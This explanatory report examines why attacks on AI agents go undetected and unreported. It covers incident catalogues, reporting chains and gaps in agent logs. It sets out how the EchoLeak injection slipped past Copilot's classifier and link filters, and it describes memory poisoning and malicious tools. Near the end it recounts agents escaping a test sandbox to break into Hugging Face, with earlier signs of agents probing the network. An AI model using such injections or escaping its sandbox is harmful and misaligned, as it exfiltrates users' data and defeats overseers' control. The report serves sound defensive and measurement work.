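# Undetected and Unreported Attacks on AI Agents: What Incident Data Can and Cannot Measure

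## What has to happen before an attack on an AI agent is counted?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, reading outside data and acting on other systems. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent asked to arrange a trip may search a mailbox, open an airline's website, fill in a form and pay. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Attackers want to use this ability for their own purposes, but nobody knows how often they succeed. An attack enters a public statistic only if somebody notices it, understands what it was and reports it, and the report is published. Cases can be lost at any of these steps.

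The best-known way to attack an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect what it does. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will later read it. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the operator's rules and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no firm separation between instructions and other content. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, co-founder of the start-up Aim Security, says this mixing of trusted and untrusted data is the basic design flaw.

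Memory poisoning exploits the notes that many agents keep between sessions. An attacker who gets a false fact or a standing instruction into those notes, such as a new bank account for a regular supplier, changes what the agent does in later sessions too, perhaps long after the page that carried the text has gone. Malicious tools exploit how an agent chooses and uses software. The agent picks a tool by reading a description that the tool's maker wrote, and it generally trusts the tool's results. The maker can therefore put instructions in the description, return falsified results, or have the tool do the requested job while also copying the data elsewhere.

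An attacked agent can keep working without crashing, using permissions its owner gave it. For example, if an assistant is allowed to read email and open web addresses, it stays within its permissions when it reads an email and then opens an address that contains the email's text. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas an incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. A reviewer who checks any single step may find nothing wrong.

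Most users do not check an agent's steps. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) notes that users tend to see only the final reply, so an attack can succeed while the reply gives no hint of it. The paper reports on a public contest in which participants tried to do harm and hide it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. No model was immune, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because the participants were there to attack the models and the organizers were watching for attacks.

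The contest has separate totals for attempts and compromises. An attempt is any attack that someone launched, whether or not it worked. A compromise is an attempt that changed what the agent did or disclosed. Realized harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, not just a demonstration that harm was possible, so a contest can produce thousands of compromises without any realized harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a firewall blocks a file that an agent tried to send out on an attacker's instruction. Official definitions differ on which of these events count. Pustozerova and colleagues take their definition of an attack from an international security standard that includes attempts, while the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm. A failed injection is therefore an attack under the security standard but not an incident under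 the OECD's definition.

### EchoLeak, from email to public record

EchoLeak is Aim Security's name for a flaw it found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. To answer an employee's question, Copilot retrieves related material from the employee's mailbox, files and chats and passes it to a language model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, saw a familiar pattern in which one system has access to private data, is exposed to an outsider's text, and has a way to send data out.

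*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of an attack that starts with an email, which anyone can send. The team wrote the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. They also repeated the instructions under several office headings, such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve the email in answer to many different questions. The email has no effect until an employee asks one of those questions.

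The compromise happens when the employee asks Copilot the question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the planted instruction to append the most sensitive item in view to the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary external links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common notation. The employee's browser then tries to load the image without a click. Microsoft's list of permitted image sources would have blocked an unknown site, so the researchers routed the request through a Teams preview service that was on the list, and this service fetched the attacker's address with the secret inside it. If this workaround had failed, the event would have been both a compromise and a near miss, because Copilot would have written the secret into a link that the browser blocked.

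The attack would have been hard for the victim to detect. The email asked its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the leak looked to the victim like a broken link or image. A similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, called ShadowLeak, was even harder for the victim to see. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the outgoing request started from the provider's servers, so there might be no sign of it in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own machines.

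People can also notice signs of an attack without recognizing it as one. An employee who notices a missing image will probably blame the software. A technician who finds the email sees what looks like a clumsy notice from human resources. To recognize the attack, someone has to connect the email, a question that an employee asked perhaps weeks later, and one image request among thousands.

The report Microsoft received came from researchers who had deliberately attacked the product. Goldman writes that Aim's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install, so they had no particular reason to look for past leaks.

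EchoLeak received a public entry in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, on 11 June 2025. Its number had been reserved two months earlier, on 9 April, according to a copy of the entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A little over a year before publication, the flaw might have received no entry at all. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had found and fixed unless customers had to act, and it announced that Microsoft would start issuing CVE entries for critical cloud flaws even when customers did not have to act. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which is only high. Under a policy of this kind, whether the public hears of a flaw can depend on the vendor's own grading.

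A CVE entry also records a flaw only once, however many times attackers have used it. The only publicly documented EchoLeak compromise is one that researchers staged themselves. Nobody has documented an attempt on a real customer or harm to one. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Gruss told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organizations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral also report no use in the wild, although their title includes "real-world". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes the case as demonstrated rather than realized because no one documented customer harm. Not all catalogues make this distinction. An AI-generated label in OECD's *Microsoft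 Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) classifies an earlier exploit by researchers against Copilot as a realized attack.

Microsoft was probably better placed than anyone to check for exploitation, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. But Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman what it searched or how far back, and the flaw was open from January or earlier until May. "No evidence of exploitation" is informative to the extent that someone looked where evidence would have been. The attack's design left very little evidence on the victim's side.

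### From compromises to published cases

EchoLeak got into the record by a side door, through researchers who already knew what they had done. A criminal's attack has to go through every stage, and the number that come out at the end is a product:

published cases = compromises × detection rate × share recognized as attacks × reporting rate × share published

Each share is calculated only from the attacks that passed the previous stage. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of real attacks that a detector or reviewer finds. In this section, the reporting rate is the share of attacks both detected and recognized as attacks that victims or operators report to a named recipient, such as a regulator or a shared database. The definition names the recipient because a company may tell only its software vendor.

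Suppose attackers compromise agents 10,000 times in a year. The shares below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Share that passes | Cases left | Cases lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | – | 10,000 | – |
| Detection | 0.2 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Recognition as an attack | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Report | 0.3 | 300 | 700 |
| Publication | 0.5 | 150 | 150 |

The public sees 150 cases. It would also see 150 in a year with only 2,000 compromises, perfect detection and the other shares unchanged (2,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). The published count is the same even though the first year had five times as many successful attacks. To work back from the count to the number of compromises, one has to divide by the product of the shares, which is 0.015 in the first year and 0.075 in the second, and one can't tell from the count alone which to use.

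There are reasonable arguments for the lower number. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that research on attacks is extensive while documented operational incidents are few, and they cite studies in which attackers preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software supply chains to sophisticated attacks on the AI model itself. Criminals tend to choose easier methods. However, those studies date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies had agents worth attacking, and prompt injection is not always difficult. Finding EchoLeak took months, but anyone who knew the method could have repeated it by sending an email. The scarcity of documented incidents also cannot settle the question by itself, because the number of documented incidents is the formula's output.

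Changes in the count over time are just as hard to interpret. If the count doubles from 150 to 300, compromises may have doubled, perhaps only because twice as many agents are running, each at the same risk as before. Or attackers may have done exactly what they did the year before, while detection improved from 0.2 to 0.4 or victims became more willing to report, from 0.3 to 0.6. If compromises fall by half to 5,000 but the detection rate triples to 0.6, published cases still rise to 225. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues decline to infer a trend in risk from their own registry.

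A count of attacks can rise because attacks are more frequent or because more agents are in use. Telling these apart requires a denominator, the number of agents, sessions or organizations exposed, to turn the count into a rate. Ten thousand compromises among 100,000 agents is a rate of one in ten, but among 100 million agents it is one in ten thousand. The choice of unit also matters. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses that had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 at more than 10,000. That figure counts organizations and doesn't show how many questions employees asked Copilot, any of which could have surfaced a planted email.

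Detectors also flag some harmless sessions as attacks. The share of harmless sessions flagged this way is the false alarm rate, and one minus that rate is the specificity. The formula above leaves out false alarms, so it counts every published case as a real attack. Harmless sessions presumably far outnumber attacked ones, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. A raw count of alerts may therefore overstate attacks even when the detector misses most of them. Formulas exist to correct the count, but they require both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

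### The dark figure

Criminologists met this problem two centuries ago and call the unrecorded part of crime the "dark figure". They trace the idea to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who wrote when national crime statistics were new and based on court records. The Crime Book's *Statistics* quotes his objection that such figures are useless unless we tacitly assume a nearly fixed ratio between the offences known to the courts and the unknown total. Here, that would mean assuming that the product of the four shares stays about the same from year to year. If it did, the count would at least show whether attacks were rising or falling, even though the true number was unknown. For AI agents the assumption looks weak, because the products, the detectors and the disclosure rules have all been changing at the same time.

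*Darkened Figures of Criminology* (Senger, 1986) defines the dark figure of crime as the crimes that people do not report to the authorities or that the authorities do not detect. *The Dark or Hidden Figure of Crime*, a textbook account by Sanchez and McLean, lists both victims who are afraid to report and victims who do not realize that they are victims. It also cites US findings that victims reported 40% of violent crimes and 33% of property crimes to the police in 2020. Researchers obtain figures like these largely by asking people what has happened to them, which can reveal a burglary that a household never reported but not a fraud that the victim still believes was an honest sale.

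An attack on an agent is undetected if no person knows about it. Unrecognized attacks, which are logged as software faults, can in practice be grouped with undetected ones. The technical remedies for both are fuller records of what the agent did, better detectors, and tests that measure how much those detectors miss. Unreported attacks are known to somebody who keeps quiet about them, and the remedies are law, incentives, and protection for those who come forward. In the worked example, a reporting duty that every company obeyed would raise the published total from 150 to 500, but it would still leave out the 9,000 compromises that nobody had recognized as attacks.

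## What do public records of attacks on AI agents show?

Publication is the last step in the chain from compromise to public record, and there is no single count of published cases. Several organizations keep catalogues, each with its own rule about what to include. If a researcher uses a malicious email to hijack an agent on a test account, one catalogue may list an attack and another a weakness. A third may list nothing until newspapers report the story, and may then list the same event more than once.

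### Where the main catalogues get their cases

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, depends on people who read the news. Its design borrows from the CVE list of software flaws, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and every incident in it has at least one report by a third party. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined the database in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), it held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these people submit articles they come across, though some also run keyword alerts. An attack on an agent therefore enters the database if somebody writes about it publicly and one of a fairly small group of people happens to read it.

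Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers one event, so editors add a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether each claim is true. Their rules for security cases exclude most of what attackers do. An unexploited vulnerability or a proof of concept doesn't normally count as an incident, although editors can file a vulnerability separately as an "issue". Under that default, EchoLeak is an issue rather than an incident. A failed attack counts as near harm only if it put a real target in credible danger and something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. The database therefore doesn't count cases where an agent recognizes planted instructions and ignores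 them, however often this happens.

Labels and dates in the database can also distort trends. The version of the guide that Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026 expands the vocabulary for agent systems but doesn't require editors to relabel every old entry. A chart of agent incidents by year based on these labels may therefore show a rise that comes partly from the change in vocabulary. When editors can't establish when an event happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, so an attack that went unnoticed for two years could appear in the year of its discovery.

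The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its entries with software instead of volunteers. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the AI-related groups, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A small model discards what looks irrelevant, a larger one checks the rest, and another writes the title, summary and labels from the top three articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, and its page gives the number of entries as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another.

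Each entry in the monitor is thus a group of news stories, so an attack that no news outlet covers is left out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares themes such as cyberattacks and privacy by their share of media coverage. A theme's share can fall while attacks of that kind increase, if journalists turn to other topics.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, keeps a knowledge base called ATLAS. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a counterpart to MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers attack ordinary computer systems. ATLAS is organized by technique, so a method tried once takes up as much room as one that criminals use every day. MITRE also runs an AI incident sharing scheme, in which organizations submit incidents and participants receive anonymized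 data about them. The scheme may include attacks that never reach the press, but it can't include those that victims fail to notice. Outsiders also can't count the incidents it holds or match them against other lists.

Each CVE entry describes a distinct flaw and comes from the people who find it and the vendors who confirm it. The list doesn't record how often attackers used a flaw, and it has no natural place for attacks that need no flaw. For example, a stranger who persuades an agent to misuse a permission its owner gave it may not have exploited any defect a vendor can patch. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat a missing CVE number as evidence either way.

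Smaller catalogues can have no reports for a year in which AI systems still had weaknesses. In the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, Krawczyk and colleagues found five public reports from 2022, three from 2023, none from 2024 and two from 2025.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General catalogues rarely record how an attack on an agent worked, so Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to do so. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE entries, vendors' and researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, for events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. The search produced 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every suspected duplicate and merged 115, leaving 487 records. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team excluded another 52 leads that did not meet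 this requirement.

Besides attacks on agents, the registry includes accidents that involved no attacker, incidents involving physical machines such as robots, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's bad output. A campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, just as an incident with a single victim does.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each case became public, and noted separately whether it involved realized harm.

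| How the case became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% depends on the mix of cases in the records, so it does not measure the chance that something goes badly wrong with an agent. Researchers who report or demonstrate a flaw usually take care not to hurt anyone, while a failure without an attacker tends to become news because it did hurt someone. Even if agents were exactly as safe as they are now, the share would drop to 27% (186 of 686) if researchers had made twice as many responsible disclosures with the same outcomes. It would rise to 89% (179 of 202) if they had published no disclosures or demonstrations.

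The 84% figure for attacks in the wild is just as misleading if it is read as the attackers' success rate. In the contest that He and Zharmagambetov describe, only about 3% of attempts succeeded. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that failed attacks seldom become public. Only 18 of the registry's records describe an attack or attempt in the wild that harmed nobody.

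Far fewer than 487 of the registry's records concern attacks on agents. Almost half of the records with realized harm (87 of 184) had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues limit their main analysis to the 336 records that involve generative AI systems and in which the agent itself acted. Their detailed breakdown of that group adds up to 56 attacks or attempts in the wild, 44 of them with realized harm. Some of the 56 may be cases in which people misused an agent against others, since the registry also includes misuse.

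The mixture of disclosure routes also explains why realized harm is more common in records on fully autonomous systems than in those on simple assistants. In the main population, the shares are 54% and 8%. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems come from attacks in the wild or accidents, compared with only 7 of the 83 assistant records. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mixture of routes, the shares became 45% and 42%, though they caution that some cells behind this adjustment contain only one or two records. Greater autonomy may well increase risk, but the registry data can't establish whether it does.

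The share of records with realized harm depends as much on the choice of sources as on the choice of population. Realized harm appears in 81 of the 336 main records, or 24%. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest source sites, which supplied just over half of the main records, raises it to 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues do not offer 40% as a corrected estimate, because the remaining records are still a selection of what people chose to publish.

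The registry is little help to a company deciding which defences to buy. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether any control worked. People seldom report attacks that a control stopped, so if a defence stopped 99 attacks and missed one, probably only the missed attack would appear in the registry. The registry also has no information on the level of tool access for any record, so it is hard to tell whether tighter permissions would have helped.

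Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products and that this is a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the cases. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when they froze the data. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. A security vendor gains from high estimates of harm, but the team coded EchoLeak as only a demonstration and declined to calculate failure rates. They also supply the data and code, so outsiders can examine the labels, though it is harder to examine what the search missed. The overlap between the 17 channels doesn't help estimate how many cases were missed, because the channels weren't random samples, which is a problem for any estimate based on overlapping lists.

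### One event, several entries

Catalogues can also overcount incidents by recording the same one more than once. Without merging, the registry would have had 602 records instead of 487, nearly a quarter more. The OECD monitor uses software to merge duplicates. For each new entry, the software retrieves the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses a language model to determine whether any of them belong together. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

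Four days is short for a security story, because a vendor may repair a flaw one month and announce it the next, and researchers may publish the technical details later still. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards, as first reports give way to analysis. The monitor also picks up composite stories, which discuss a pattern across many cases or a general danger rather than a single event.

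Duplicate and composite stories can greatly distort incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues show this with an example about chatbots and self-harm, not attacks. They searched the OECD monitor for US incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw entries rose almost tenfold in a year, but the remaining cases are too few to support any trend.

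One entry can also cover many events, so the number of entries can be far lower than the number of harms. In the same exercise, 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

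Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for harms that affect millions of people, but much less safe for successful attacks on agents, where the whole public record may contain a few dozen real cases and duplicates could easily outnumber them. Their method, which compares trends in harm with trends in use, also works poorly for deliberate harm. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and nobody reports failed attempts.

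### Searching public posts and transcripts

Users sometimes post evidence that no journalist reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chat links in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or defy instructions. They studied AI systems that misbehave on their own, not attacks on agents, but researchers could search for attacks in much the same way.

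The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain either a term for misbehaviour or an expression of shock or alarm, and include an image or a chat link. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, reduced these to 183,420. A stronger model then read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, treating unclear cases as ordinary errors. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and checked the most widely shared cases by hand, 698 incidents remained.

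To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good result, but the test doesn't measure how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour of interest, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the posts screened in the real stream reached the threshold. If the model wrongly passed 0.25% of the screened posts, roughly 450 of the 895 posts that passed would be false, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect that error rate. The test also doesn't measure how many real cases the search terms missed.

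The count also depends on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score for clear evidence that is partial, concerns minor behaviour or raises some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182. Some screenshots may also be faked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering out jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but could not eliminate it. They consider shared chat links more reliable because users can't alter them, though even a genuine link may omit how the user set up the conversation.

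Such a search finds a case only if a user notices something odd, thinks it worth posting, has an account on X and is free to share it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this to favour dramatic events and technically skilled users, and to leave out many developers bound by confidentiality. An attack on an agent is even less likely to be found, because the search relied partly on expressions of surprise and a well-made injection like EchoLeak gives the user little reason to be surprised. Such a search should therefore find clumsy attacks far more often than competent ones.

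Attacks can also appear in records of AI misbehaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which an outsider manipulated an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury into transferring tokens worth about $270,000. Because the case is in a collection about AI misbehaviour, someone who searched only for catalogues of attacks would miss it.

Monthly incidents in the study rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, which makes a general increase in talk about AI misbehaviour a less likely explanation. But nobody knows how many agents were running each month, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or a change in what people post could explain the rise. They also report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Even allowing for many false positives, this is good evidence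 that a catalogue that relies mainly on news reports misses events that users have already made public.

### What the records can support

A single well-documented case can prove that an attack mechanism exists, even if the catalogue containing it is biased. A demonstration proves that an attack can work against a real product, and a case in the wild proves that someone has used it. Research occasionally proves both. In one demonstration in the registry, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part, which is enough to refute a claim that the attack works only in the lab.

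Public records also give a minimum count, once duplicates and false claims are removed. The registry's 44 harmful cases in the wild are a fair starting point for counting cases in which a generative agent acted, after excluding any misuse by the agent's own user. Each case still needs checking, because a supporting quotation proves only that a source made a claim. The count covers episodes rather than victims, since a campaign gets one record. It will also be out of date, because attacks may be disclosed months later. It gives no maximum and can't be converted to a rate without a denominator. NASA places a similar limit on aviation's voluntary reports, which, as Kumar and colleagues note, cannot show how often events happen overall.

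Perhaps the most practical use of public records is designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent covers three of the registry's twelve types of target (workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents), and every case hides the attacker's instruction in a tool's output. The registry's categories also include memory stores, plug-ins and systems of several agents. A tester can rebuild a documented attack on one of these in a safe environment and see whether an agent resists it, without knowing how common the attack is. Kumar and colleagues advise against using the number of records to decide what to test first, since a type of target may have few records because few researchers have examined it.

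## Why can an agent's own logs miss an attack?

Before a case can enter any of these catalogues, somebody has to work out what happened. For an attack on an AI agent, that depends largely on the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and memory changes. A typical company computer log instead contains who signed in, which files they opened and which addresses their machines contacted. During an EchoLeak attack, such a log would contain the employee's question and the image request, but not the text of the email that connected them. Without that text, an investigator has little chance of finding the attack.

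### What an investigator needs

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They especially emphasize the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step, including the results of earlier tool calls. The table gives the main records on their list and adds the model version, which the list omits.

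| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full context at each step | What the model had read when it acted |
| Outside documents, with source and version | Where a hidden instruction came from |
| Memory reads and writes | When a false entry appeared and which later sessions used it |
| Tool calls, with arguments and responses | What the agent did and what it got back |
| Identity and credentials | Whose permissions the agent used |
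| Delegation chain and messages between agents | Who or what started the task, and where it went wrong |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |

The experts' list separates what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have access to 30 tools and use only two. Its design may require a person to approve every payment, but its user may have switched on automatic approval. An investigator with only the design documents would wrongly conclude that a person had checked each payment.

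Some agents act under an employee's own account, so the mail server's log contains her name whether she or the agent sent a message. When agents pass tasks to other agents, an investigator also has to trace a task back to its source, because a request for the customer list that would be routine from the sales manager is an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page.

A commentary for company lawyers on Mondaq suggests a test in which a company picks one important task that an agent performs and tries to establish, from records alone, which model and configuration ran, which credentials the agent used and whom it contacted. The company also checks which records somebody could edit and which would still exist 90 days later. Probably few companies could answer all of these questions today. The experts' list is based on opinion rather than trials with real cases, and Pustozerova and colleagues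 do not settle which items should be mandatory or how long before and after an incident the records should cover.

### How the evidence disappears

A log may contain the address of a web page without its text. An attacker who controls the page can add a hidden instruction, wait for the agent to read it and then restore the original. An investigator who opens the address later will find nothing wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version of any outside material, or keeping a full copy if it has no version numbers or if the agent can change it. Storing a hash, a short code computed from the content, takes less storage than a full copy. An investigator can use it to prove that a page has changed, but not to recover the earlier text.

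The context may also be lost, because software assembles it for each step and doesn't keep it afterward unless someone has decided to save it. A saved chat is a poor substitute because it leaves out the material the agent retrieved to write its answer.

Companies also delete logs to save money or protect privacy. Some model vendors offer contracts under which they keep no prompts or answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want such a contract, but if it doesn't keep its own copy of the context, no copy exists.

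Even when the records survive, they may be split among several companies. The model vendor processes the context, the customer's software carries out the tool calls, and a third company may run the tool. None of them can see the whole attack, and each may need a contract or a court order to get the others' records. Their clocks may also disagree. Suppose the vendor's clock runs ten seconds ahead of the customer's. If an agent reads a malicious email and sends out a file three seconds later, the combined logs will show the file leaving before the agent read the email.

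A complete log can still be hard to interpret. A browser agent's log may record only the position of a click on a page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". Security researchers call this the semantic gap. It gets worse once the website changes its layout, because nobody can then tell what was at that position.

An investigator who lacks part of the trace may rerun the agent to see whether it does the same thing. It often doesn't, because a language model can respond differently to identical input, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. A few failed replays are therefore weak evidence that there was no attack. If an injection works 3% of the time, for example, there is a 54% chance that 20 replays will all fail (0.97 to the power of 20), even with the original context and model. It would take 99 replays to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

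### Poisoned in January, discovered in September

Short log retention is an especially serious problem with memory poisoning, because months may pass between the attack and the harm. The EU's AI Act requires logging over the lifetime of high-risk AI systems, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may pass before anyone recognizes a compromise built up in small steps. The EU has also deferred its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another.

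A company might use an agent to handle invoices and keep its full logs for six months, even though such an agent would probably not count as high-risk. One of the company's suppliers might send a bill once a year.

| Date | Event | What the logs contain on 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The agent reads an email with a hidden instruction and saves a false bank account for the supplier | Nothing, because this log expired in July |
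| 13 January to 23 March | The agent consults the false entry when it answers questions about the supplier | Nothing |
| 24 March to 9 September | The agent goes on consulting the entry | The entry, but not its origin |
| 10 September | The agent pays the annual bill into the false account | The payment, the account number and the identity used |
| 24 September | The supplier asks for its money, and an investigation begins | – |

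The investigator can prove where the money went and that the false entry was already in memory on 24 March. She can't tell from the logs whether an attacker put it there, an employee mistyped a number or the model generated a wrong one. The original email may still be in somebody's mailbox, but she has no date or sender to search for. The company may well record the loss as a payment error. If it does, the attack goes unrecognized, and nobody checks whether the same email reached other agents.

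Nine months of logs would have covered the 255 days between the email and the investigation, but would have been too short if the supplier billed in December. It would be better to keep the source of each memory entry for as long as the entry exists. This should also take little storage, because an agent writes to its memory far less often than it reads. In the example, the investigator could have opened the false entry and found the January email attached.

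### Rebuilding the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment. The agents were the attackers rather than the target, so the incident doesn't belong in a count of attacks on agents, but it is a good test of how much investigators can reconstruct from logs.

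Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. So an investigator may have the logs but be unable to use the best tools to read them.

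*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Investigators rebuilt it from Hugging Face's own platform logs and logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Matching the two sets let investigators connect a command on the outside computer with its effect inside Hugging Face. However, they retrieved only some of the agents' logs from that computer while trying to stop the intrusion. The 17,600 actions are those Hugging Face could recover, and the total is unknown.

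Outsiders recovered less of the evidence. The security company HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had left tools and stolen data. It catalogued 544 objects (547 according to another of its pages) and retrieved 510. According to the company's account on SC Media, the uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign of about 108 hours, or about 8%. Only part of the activity in those hours passed through the two repositories. HiddenLayer could follow some of the operation command by command, but it could not extrapolate to the rest.

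For several days, neither company could identify the other side of the attack from its own records. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with another online service. The companies could make a convincing match only by comparing their records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and its evidence also included OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

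OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, one of its monitoring tools flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced this to an earlier round of the same kind of test and saw that the agents were using a software server as an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run need not stop. Better logs would not have helped much at this point, because the company had detected the behaviour but had not recognized how serious it was.

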